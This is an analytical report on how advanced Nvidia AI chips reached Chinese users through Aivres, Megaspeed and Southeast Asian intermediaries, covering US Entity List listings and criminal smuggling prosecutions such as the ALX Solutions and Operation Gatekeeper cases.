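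US filings are unlikely to settle exactly who owns Aivres. The company does not publicly disclose its ownership, and California requires private companies to report their officers and directors but not their shareholders. WireScreen, a service that compiles Chinese corporate records, identifies Aivres as Inspur's US subsidiary. All the competing accounts name a Chinese owner, so "Chinese-owned" is a safe description. The exact chain of ownership matters mainly for the Affiliates Rule, which applies to stakes of at least 50%.

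Inspur Electronic's shares fell 3.8% on the first trading day after The New York Times published its findings about Aivres. Investors seem to have thought the company still had something to lose, perhaps the group's supply of Nvidia chips rather than a subsidiary, but one day's fall is weak evidence.

### The exports to Southeast Asia

The New York Times published those findings on 6 September 2026. Its reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts. The newsletter AInauten's *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips* reproduces the Times article's headline and opening summary.

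Their total was $5.6 billion over 23 months, or about $240 million a month. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than half of the total.

Such totals come from customs declarations, in which an importer or its agent states what has arrived, who sent it and what it is worth. Data companies such as ImportGenius collect these records, tidy the names and sell access to the data. The importing country's records are especially useful for AI servers, which often travel by air, because US authorities release cargo manifests for ships but not for aircraft.

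In October 2025, an earlier New York Times investigation reproduced one of these entries. The importer was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, which bought most of its Nvidia hardware from Aivres.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 27 June 2024 |
| Exporter | Aivres Systems Inc, San Jose, California |
| Importer | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, Klang, Malaysia |
| Tariff code | 8471809000 |
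| Product | Kaytus server, model SA6688, with H800 modules |
| Route | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air |
| Declared value | $25,416,423 |

The tariff code is a catch-all for computer units, so the product description is needed to tell a restricted AI server from an ordinary machine. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, already needed a licence for export to China by then, but Aivres could send it to an independent Malaysian company.

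The entry has no server count, and its product description breaks off mid-word. Sharetronic's 308 servers cost $92 million, or about $300,000 each. At that price, $25.4 million would buy about 85 servers, with about 680 chips in total. This estimate is rough because the models, chips and markets all differed.

Adding up thousands of entries like this gives a reasonable minimum for what Aivres shipped. The total may miss shipments with vague descriptions or misspelled company names, so the newspaper had good reason to say "at least". The Blackwell figure is somewhat less certain than the overall total because it depends on identifying the chips as well as the exporter.

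Customs declarations are much less useful for finding the final user, because they only follow a server to its first delivery. If the importer resells the server within Malaysia, there may be no further entry, and if someone smuggles it out, any paperwork is likely to be false. Someone in Shanghai can also remotely use a server that stays in Malaysia, and customs data would not show this.

The reporters needed other evidence to identify the servers' users. They found that some of the data-centre and technology companies receiving the equipment rent computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Kommersant names two of the recipients, Megaspeed and Aolani, both with operations in Malaysia. The analysis therefore gives good evidence that Chinese companies used Aivres servers outside China, but it does not establish how many of the $5.6 billion worth of machines, if any, entered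 China.

### From Aivres to a Shanghai start-up

The Wall Street Journal traced one sale to the end user in an article published on 12 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025), a notice on the law firm's news page, gives the article's full title and date.

Aivres found a client for Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company, before Indosat had bought any hardware. The client and final user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that representatives of the university took part in the negotiations, while PC Gamer describes them as representatives of Qi. Both name INF Tech as the signatory.

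With that contract in place, Indosat bought 32 racks of Blackwell chips from Aivres for about $100 million. The price works out as follows:

- $100 million ÷ 32 racks ≈ $3.1 million a rack
- $100 million ÷ 2,304 chips ≈ $43,000 a chip

Tom's Hardware reported that the racks were installed in Jakarta by October 2025, while PC Gamer and later Asia Times wrote that they went on to China. The Jakarta account is almost certainly right. PC Gamer reported in the same article that export-control lawyers considered the arrangement consistent with US rules, which they could not have said about unlicensed Blackwell racks in China. A telecom company that had signed up a customer for computing services would also be unlikely to give away the computers it needed to provide them.

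Each party's legal position was fairly straightforward. Nvidia sold to an American company. Aivres exported to Indosat, an Indonesian company, and the 2023 rule did not require a licence for that export. Indosat kept the racks, so there was no reexport. INF Tech only used them over a network, which US rules did not generally restrict at the time. Neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List.

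Aivres had brought the Chinese client to the deal, so it could not plausibly have claimed not to know who would use the chips. That knowledge was not a legal problem with a civilian customer, but it would have mattered a great deal if Aivres had reason to think the work involved weapons or military intelligence. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Critics of such deals reply that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, whatever its current business, which is more an argument for changing the rules than evidence that anyone broke them.

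Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that a rule from the administration's last days would have let the government examine the buyers of chips as well as the exporters. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Kendler said the government is now "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence". In the Indosat sale, that left much of the checking to Aivres, which stood to earn money from the deal.

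Nvidia replied that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive products, and criticised the Biden-era controls as costly and harmful to innovation. Its answer covers Aivres but not Indosat, the Indonesian buyer, or the Chinese user. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same regulatory checks: "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." Aivres did not respond.

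### ByteDance's much larger order

The next sale that the Journal described was much larger than the Indosat sale. In March, Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reported, citing the Journal, that ByteDance planned to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, was to buy the systems from Aivres and run them.

The plan involved about 36,000 chips, enough to fill 500 racks of 72. The Reuters text calls them B200s, but the summary above it says B300s. The hardware would have cost more than $2.5 billion, which is at least $5 million a rack, or $69,000 a chip. That is about 60% more per chip than Indosat paid. The difference could be due to a newer model, or to networking and storage equipment included in the total.

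These two prices allow a rough estimate of the number of chips in the trade records. Three billion dollars of Blackwell computers would contain about 69,000 chips at Indosat's price and about 43,000 at Aolani's. RiCloud AI's proposed lease, at $50,000 a chip, falls between the two prices.

The $2.5 billion that Reuters reported was for a plan that might still change, so adding it to The New York Times' total would be a mistake. That total runs to February 2026 and may already include some of the Aolani systems. Others may have arrived later or not at all.

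The purpose of the equipment is clearer than in many chip cases. Chinese technology companies have announced deals to buy computing power abroad, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times objected to Western newspapers calling such partnerships loopholes. The Eastmoney columnist said Aivres also benefits Inspur by keeping its AI hardware business supplied while the group moves from Nvidia chips to Chinese ones.

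### Whether Aivres buys for Inspur

Eastern Mirror notes that US law forbids companies anywhere in the world to buy restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted company. Aivres's legal position therefore depends heavily on whom it buys for.

Whether Aivres's chip purchases break US export controls depends on who orders and receives the hardware, not just on who owns the company. If Aivres buys chips, builds servers and sells them to its own customers, the hardware never goes to Inspur, even if the profits do. The answer would be different if Inspur placed the orders or ended up with the machines. Sharing engineering files could also break the rules, because sending controlled technology to a parent in China that is on the US Entity List is itself an export. No published account of Aivres documents such a transfer.

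The New York Times found that Aivres appeared to exploit several gaps in the export rules and was an important part of how Inspur got around the restrictions. The newspaper's most suggestive evidence concerns another company, Maginfra, which imported more than $700 million of servers into China from Malaysia in six months. More than 1,500 of them had prices typical of advanced AI equipment. If nearly all the money went on those servers, they cost around $470,000 each, close to the $400,000 in RiCloud AI's proposal for B300 machines. At eight chips a server, they would hold about 12,000 chips.

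Maginfra has no direct corporate link to Inspur on paper, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. The newspaper also found that Chinese universities, including some involved in defence research, had sought or obtained Maginfra and Inspur servers containing advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a division of a Chinese state-owned bank.

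William George, research director at ImportGenius, said it was hard to look at these signs without thinking of a Chinese state-backed network for evading export controls. The Maginfra records make smuggling or false declarations a serious possibility, because Nvidia could not sell its best chips to China. They are weaker evidence against Aivres, because many companies ship AI servers to Malaysia, and a price can suggest a class of machine without identifying its maker or its chips. Serial numbers could show whether any server Maginfra imported had left California under Aivres's name, but the published findings include no matching serial numbers.

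The Liberty Times (自由時報) reported that federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, but that the state of the inquiry was unclear. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

Aivres and Inspur did not respond to The New York Times in October 2025 or September 2026. Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the September questions either, and AMD declined to comment on its dealings with Aivres. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said that Nvidia does not support diversion, that it sells to well-known partners, and that it works with them to make sure every sale complies with US export controls. Nvidia knows Aivres well, and the company had Inspur in its name until 2023, so it is harder for Nvidia to argue that it did not know about the link.

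In late November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia over suspected diversion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026). If the instruction applies to Aivres, the company loses a market that took at least $5.6 billion of its exports in under two years.

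## Megaspeed, the Singapore buyer on the US trade blacklist

Megaspeed International, Aivres's best-documented foreign customer, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between June 2024 and June 2025 it bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, most of it from Aivres. Unlike the two California companies, Megaspeed is on the Entity List, and the US government has acknowledged a criminal investigation into it.

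### The split from 7Road

Megaspeed was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, until the two separated in 2023. The New York Times found that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. According to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Megaspeed has existed in Singapore since September 2015, originally under the name 7Road International. In March 2023 it took its present name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became managing director that month. In November 2023 a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner, and Huang's term as managing director ended.

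The change of owner mattered legally because, under the headquarters test, a subsidiary of 7Road would have needed a licence to receive the chips that Megaspeed later imported into Malaysia, while an independent Singapore company did not.

It is hard to tell how independent Megaspeed was. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed's director was based in Shanghai and also owned its parent company. At the parent's address, the newspaper found an accounting firm where nobody knew how to reach him. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office told the newspaper that most of the directors lived in China and most of the clients were Chinese. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a building where Straits Times reporters later found an interior design firm.

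Company records are also a poor guide to Alice Huang's role. They show her term as a director ending in November 2023, but US investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. She therefore seems to have held a senior position for about 21 months without being a registered director, which anyone vetting Megaspeed mainly from the company register would have missed.

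### The purchases

Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Malaysian import records show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware to Speedmatrix over the following year, worth a little under $10 million each on average. About half the total value arrived in the first three months. Megaspeed accounted for less than 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales, which were about $115 billion a year, but its purchases were still very large for a new company. When a reporter visited its Singapore office, two employees were there.

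According to Liang, Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported through Megaspeed's affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's total is probably higher mainly because it includes more affiliates or more kinds of hardware. The smaller figure covers only restricted products that went to Speedmatrix. Later deliveries probably do not explain most of the gap, because The New York Times found that shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025.

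The New York Times could not establish where the money came from. Some of it may have come from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that is owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Borrowing from a Chinese company would not make Megaspeed Chinese-owned, but it could matter legally, because a purchase that is lawful for an independent company may be unlawful if that company is acting for a Chinese one.

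### What US officials suspected and what Nvidia found

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a data centre in Malaysia to find out why Megaspeed was buying so much. Some of the Nvidia hardware there was still in its boxes. Officials regard this as a warning sign, because a smuggler can show an inspector the goods and then ship them elsewhere.

The boxes could also have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed had received roughly $1 billion of equipment in three months, which would be more than 3,000 servers at $300,000 each, about what Sharetronic paid. Installing that many takes time, power and a lot of cabling. The boxes justified a second visit, but they did not show that anything had left Malaysia. US officials suspected that some chips had gone on to China, but people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times in October 2025 that the officials had no conclusive evidence.

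The evidence that Chinese companies used the chips is stronger. The newspaper found that Megaspeed had put hardware in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Providing remote access was not necessarily illegal at the time, unlike shipping the same servers to China without a licence.

Nvidia checked both the ownership and the hardware. Its compliance team concluded that a company headquartered outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, and that it had no Chinese shareholders. The ownership finding is consistent with the register, but the finding about who operated Megaspeed is harder to reconcile with a director based in Shanghai and a chief executive who was not listed as a director. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that the ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned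 organisations were among "many red flags".

Nvidia also said its employees had visited Megaspeed's sites several times. After a visit in October 2025, Nvidia reported no evidence of diversion and described the business as a small commercial cloud that US rules allowed. Such visits provide some evidence, especially if employees match serial numbers against sales records, but Nvidia's statement to the newspaper didn't include a count of chips.

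The statement also left out that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, four months earlier. In October, Nvidia confirmed only that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, and did not explain why. Readers of those comments would have had no reason to think that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. Nvidia could reasonably have done so as a precaution, without having found any wrongdoing.

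Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to check its compliance and make a full inventory of its GPUs. A published inventory with serial numbers could be much better evidence of whether GPUs were diverted than the company's denials or Nvidia's assurances.

### The criminal investigation

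The Department of Justice (2026) published the fullest official account of the case on 17 November, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

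The statement promises to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. It gives no number of chips and announces no charges. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), published a week later, also found no report of charges. Singapore police are separately investigating Megaspeed, and Malaysian authorities are investigating one of its subsidiaries.

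The two departments issued the statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but did not identify the reports. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, took these to be articles in The New York Times and Bloomberg. The articles reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior official, Jeff Kessler. According to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, Commerce officials deny that Kessler told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered with their work.

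The statement does not settle this dispute, because it gives no date for the handover to the Justice Department and does not mention Teter. The pause could also have been routine. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to the prosecutors, who often ask other agencies to stand back while they build a criminal case. The Commerce Department's inquiry could therefore have stopped while the government's investigation continued. Whether Nvidia's approach had anything to do with the pause remains in dispute.

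The case became prominent after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 over personal relationships, including one with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia had vetted Megaspeed and vouched for it, so disclosure of the relationship raised doubts about how independent those checks had been. Congressional committee chairs asked for a briefing, and a shareholder sued Nvidia's officers and directors in a complaint that cites statements about Megaspeed.

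Alice Huang has also faced claims of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies them, and 黃 reported that the Justice Department had reached no such finding by mid-November. The joint statement does not mention the claims.

### The Entity List notice of 23 November

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were helping, or would help, to divert advanced computing hardware to unauthorised uses or users.

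To list a company on this ground, BIS does not have to prove that a diversion took place. It needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or might well do so. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) pointed out that the notice describes no shipment and names no recipient. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives suspected diversion to China as the reason, although the sentence in which BIS states its ground mentions no destination.

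The notice does not explain how the seven companies are connected, but Liang's account of their ownership fills most of the gap.

| Company | Country in the BIS notice | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main company, formerly 7Road International |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba company with a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |
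| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary that imported the Nvidia hardware |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary |

The addresses in the notice support this. Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed are listed at the same three addresses, and MSFusion is listed at the unit next door to one of them, in a shopping complex in Johor. PT Megaspeed may actually be an Indonesian company, since "PT" is the Indonesian equivalent of "Ltd". Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as listed under Malaysia.

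Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights and reputation. BIS did not list Alibaba itself.

Supplying these seven companies with anything covered by US export regulations, including ordinary computers, software and spare parts, requires a licence, which BIS will presume it should refuse. Goods already on their way on 23 November may still arrive under the old terms until 23 December. The committee of government departments that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

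The listing probably had little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and four days before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The listing adds the presumption of refusal and covers a much wider range of goods. Keeping thousands of servers running without American spare parts would be difficult.

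The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reason to name each company separately. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027, so for now a listing does not automatically cover a company's unnamed subsidiaries.

Malaysia's response may hurt Megaspeed more than the listing itself. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysian authorities are advising all data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The Entity List restricts new deliveries but does not switch off machines a company already has. An operator that follows the Malaysian advice could switch them off, and Megaspeed would then need a US licence to move its servers to another country.

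*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS posted the notice a few hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. The timing attracted attention but is weak evidence that one decision caused the other. Critics had more reason to ask why the listing took so long. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that the Commerce Department was delaying the listing, and Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the department's handling of the case.

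### Servers in Chinese credit records

Two days after the listing, Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reported that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, worth $270 million, to raise money. Reuters found them in dozens of filings from a Chinese central bank registry of equipment that companies have used to secure loans and leases. The filings also covered $31 million of networking equipment.

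The total of 764 appears to have two parts. Between May and December 2024, Century Litong entered into five leasing arrangements covering up to 512 servers, valued at about $200 million. In April 2026, another company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged 252 computing modules to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan.

Century Litong, like RiCloud AI, is a preferred cloud partner of Nvidia. Corporate records tie two of Alice Huang's relatives to Century Litong and related companies, and an investment company linked to those relatives once had an interest in the business that founded Century Litong. By mid-2024 a manufacturer, Lettall Electronic, owned all of Century Litong. The family ties link Century Litong to Huang, but they do not mean that she owned the servers or arranged the financing.

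One entry describes 128 servers at a data centre in Shanghai, with eight graphics processors each:

128 × 8 = 1,024 chips

The entry values the servers at up to $450,000 each, or about $56,000 a chip, and gives their combined computing power as "989 PFLOPs". One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, so each chip would perform about 966 trillion:

989,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 966

That is close to the H100's 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and whoever filled in the form may have multiplied the H100's figure by a round 1,000. The weaker H20 does not match the declared figure, because 1,024 H20s would provide only about 152 petaflops. If the declared figure is right and refers to 16-bit numbers, the servers probably contained chips from the H100's family.

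That does not prove they were smuggled. The H800 belongs to the same family and has the same computing power on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until the rules changed in autumn 2023. A lease signed in 2024 may cover older machines, since companies often raise cash against equipment they already own. Reuters acknowledged that the records do not show whether the servers contained chips barred from export to China, or when and how the equipment arrived. Even less is known about the 252 modules, because the documents do not give their location.

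The records do not connect any of these servers to Megaspeed's purchases either. The earliest lease dates from May 2024, before Speedmatrix's first known shipment in June, so Speedmatrix probably did not supply that batch. The dates do not rule it out as the source of later batches.

An inventory at the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers into a large network. Builders of AI systems often install about one such card per GPU, so these would be enough for more than twice the 4,096 GPUs in 512 eight-GPU servers. The site may have held many more AI servers than the leases cover, though storage and ordinary servers also use these cards.

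An arm of AVIC, a Chinese state-backed aviation and defence group, financed another 128 servers, worth $57 million. The financing does not show that the military used them. Tencent, which owns about 10% of the gaming company that developed the Shanghai site, told Reuters that it had never owned or operated the project or had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed. Nvidia, Century Litong, Lettall and AVIC did not respond.

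The headline of the GameBusiness.jp article on Nvidia's halt to shipments refers to Blackwell racks installed in a Chinese data centre and to a company linked to Alice Huang. A claim about Blackwell chips would be more serious than one about the older H800s, which could have been bought before they needed a licence, because Nvidia has never been free to sell Blackwell chips to China without one.

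### Aperia's Dell servers

Bloomberg traced another group of servers from a buyer in Singapore to a company in Shanghai. Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers containing H800 chips. Chinese government filings later linked the servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Agence France-Presse reported that Alice Huang founded Longteng.

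This evidence is more specific than the credit records because it identifies the chip and an earlier buyer outside China. It involves Dell rather than Aivres, so whatever happened to these servers did not depend on a Chinese-owned supplier in California.

But Bloomberg could not determine how Longteng obtained the servers or whether Alice Huang was involved. It is also unclear when the servers entered China, and therefore whether sending them there would have required a licence. If they arrived after the H800 rules changed, somebody probably reexported them without a licence, though not necessarily Aperia, which could have sold them to an intermediary.

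## American companies charged with smuggling Nvidia chips to China

Federal prosecutors have brought at least five criminal cases since August 2025 over Nvidia chips that allegedly went from the United States to China without a licence. Two concern small companies in the Los Angeles area, ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer. The others concern a supposed real-estate company in Florida, a shell company in Texas, and people connected with Supermicro, a large American maker of AI servers. In every case prosecutors allege that somebody lied about what the goods were, where they were going or who would receive them. They have made no such allegation about RiCloud AI or Aivres, whose Chinese ownership reporters found in company filings.

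### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions opened in El Monte, east of Los Angeles, in 2022, shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips. According to court papers described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, the company had three known employees: Chuan Geng, who handled its finances, Shiwei Yang, its secretary, and a chief executive whom the papers did not name.

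Between August 2023 and July 2024, ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Supermicro, telling the server maker that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*, a Reuters report syndicated by Devdiscourse, describes one 2023 invoice, worth $28,453,855, for which ALX named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not verify that the chips had arrived and found that the customer did not exist at the address given.

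The invoice is too large to cover only 200 or so chips:

$28.45 million ÷ 200 ≈ $142,000 a chip

That is nearly three times the price per chip in RiCloud AI's proposed lease of newer B300 servers. The invoice probably included other hardware, or the published count of H100s is too low. Sharetronic paid about $300,000 per server, and at that price the same money would have bought about 95 servers with about 760 chips.

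The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other people's goods, so they are rarely the final users of AI chips. ALX received payments from businesses in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, but none from the shipping and freight-forwarding companies.

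The complaint has stronger evidence than shipments to a forwarder and payments from a customer's affiliate in another country, which an honest exporter might also have. US customs officers checked the December 2024 shipment and found H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards powerful enough to need a licence for China. Prosecutors say the label misdescribed the contents. Agents also searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, where they found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. If prosecutors have described the messages accurately, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

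In August 2025 prosecutors charged Geng and Yang with violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Neither they nor ALX had applied for a licence.

At least one of the two has probably since been convicted. On 16 January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). On 12 June, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The charge, place and value all fit ALX, but neither notice names the defendant or the company in its opening lines. If the sentence is from this case, it is far below the 20-year maximum.

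Nvidia told reporters that the arrests showed smuggling to be "a nonstarter", saying that it usually relies on well-known partners and that diverted chips get no service, support or updates. The point about partners is not convincing here, because ALX allegedly got its chips from Supermicro, a well-known partner, by naming false customers. Supermicro said that it was committed to complying with export rules and would cooperate with the authorities. The complaint treats Supermicro as the supplier, not as a participant in the alleged smuggling.

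### What makes an export criminal

The Export Control Reform Act is the 2018 law behind the export regulations. To convict someone under it in a case like this one, the government has to prove four things beyond reasonable doubt:

- Somebody exported the item, reexported it or transferred it abroad, or else attempted or agreed to do so.
- The item needed a licence for its real destination or recipient.
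- Nobody had obtained that licence.
- The defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

Knowingly sending an H100 to Shanghai without a licence is the same offence whether the exporter is an American family business or the subsidiary of a Chinese conglomerate, because the exporter's ownership is not an element of the offence.

Most of these shipments went first to countries where an independent buyer needed no licence at the time. But under the regulations, goods that pass through Malaysia on their way to China count as exports to China. In a Los Angeles case described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid when the goods left the United States, so a customs officer would have had no reason to ask for a licence.

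The US Department of Justice (2025) charged Benlin Yuan, a defendant in the Texas investigation, with conspiracy to violate the act and the regulations. In a conspiracy, the crime is the agreement, so prosecutors can bring the charge even if agents stop the goods at the airport.

BIS can impose civil fines on an exporter that broke the rules by mistake, but to send someone to prison, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful, which is usually the hardest part of the case. They therefore rely heavily on evidence of false labels and invented customers. People also falsify customs papers for other reasons, such as saving tax, but someone who invents a customer in Singapore for chips going to China probably knows that naming the real destination would cause trouble.

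The table sets the allegations against ALX beside what is publicly known of the two companies in the CBS report.

| Element | ALX Solutions (alleged) | Aivres | RiCloud AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | More than 20 shipments | Billions of dollars of declared exports | None known |
| Licence needed | Yes, because the goods were going to China | Not for the independent Malaysian and Indonesian buyers it declared, under the rules of the time | No known export to license |
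| Licence missing | Yes, nobody applied | No required licence known to be missing | Does not arise |
| Wilfulness | False customers and labels, messages on phones | No known false declaration or incriminating message | No evidence |

For RiCloud AI, the public record lacks even the first element, an export.

Aivres exported controlled chips, so its case depends on the other three. Its most likely weak point is its customer Megaspeed, which is now under criminal investigation. If prosecutors showed that Megaspeed was run from China or was passing servers on to China, some of Aivres's shipments to it would have needed a licence. Prosecutors would still have to show that Aivres knew. A seller deceived by its customer, as Supermicro appears to have been by ALX, would not have known, but one that helped with the deception or deliberately ignored obvious signs of it could be guilty. Nothing published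 so far shows that Aivres did either.

### The real-estate company in Tampa

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people living in the United States with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. The defendants include people in Florida and Alabama. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies two of the four as American citizens. 3DTested's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* wrongly describes all four as American.

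Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, was a front and never completed a property deal. Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) reported that the defendants sent chips through Malaysia without applying for licences. The head of the Justice Department's national security division also accused them of falsifying paperwork and creating fake contracts.

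According to 3DTested, 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, or about $9,700 per chip if divided among the 400 A100s alone. A low price is plausible for a chip released in 2020, but the payments were also supposed to help fund the hardware that agents intercepted, so they are a poor measure of what the whole scheme was worth.

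On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes still described the account of Janford as an allegation and reported no plea or verdict for any of the four.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, has produced the clearest convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind.

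The falsehoods concerned both the buyer and the goods. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the company bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad under descriptions such as "adapter modules". According to EconoTimes, a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand.

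Hao Global and Hsu received more than $50 million from China, according to Dallas Express' *Houston man pleads guilty in $160M Nvidia AI chip smuggling ring*. Across the whole investigation, the authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

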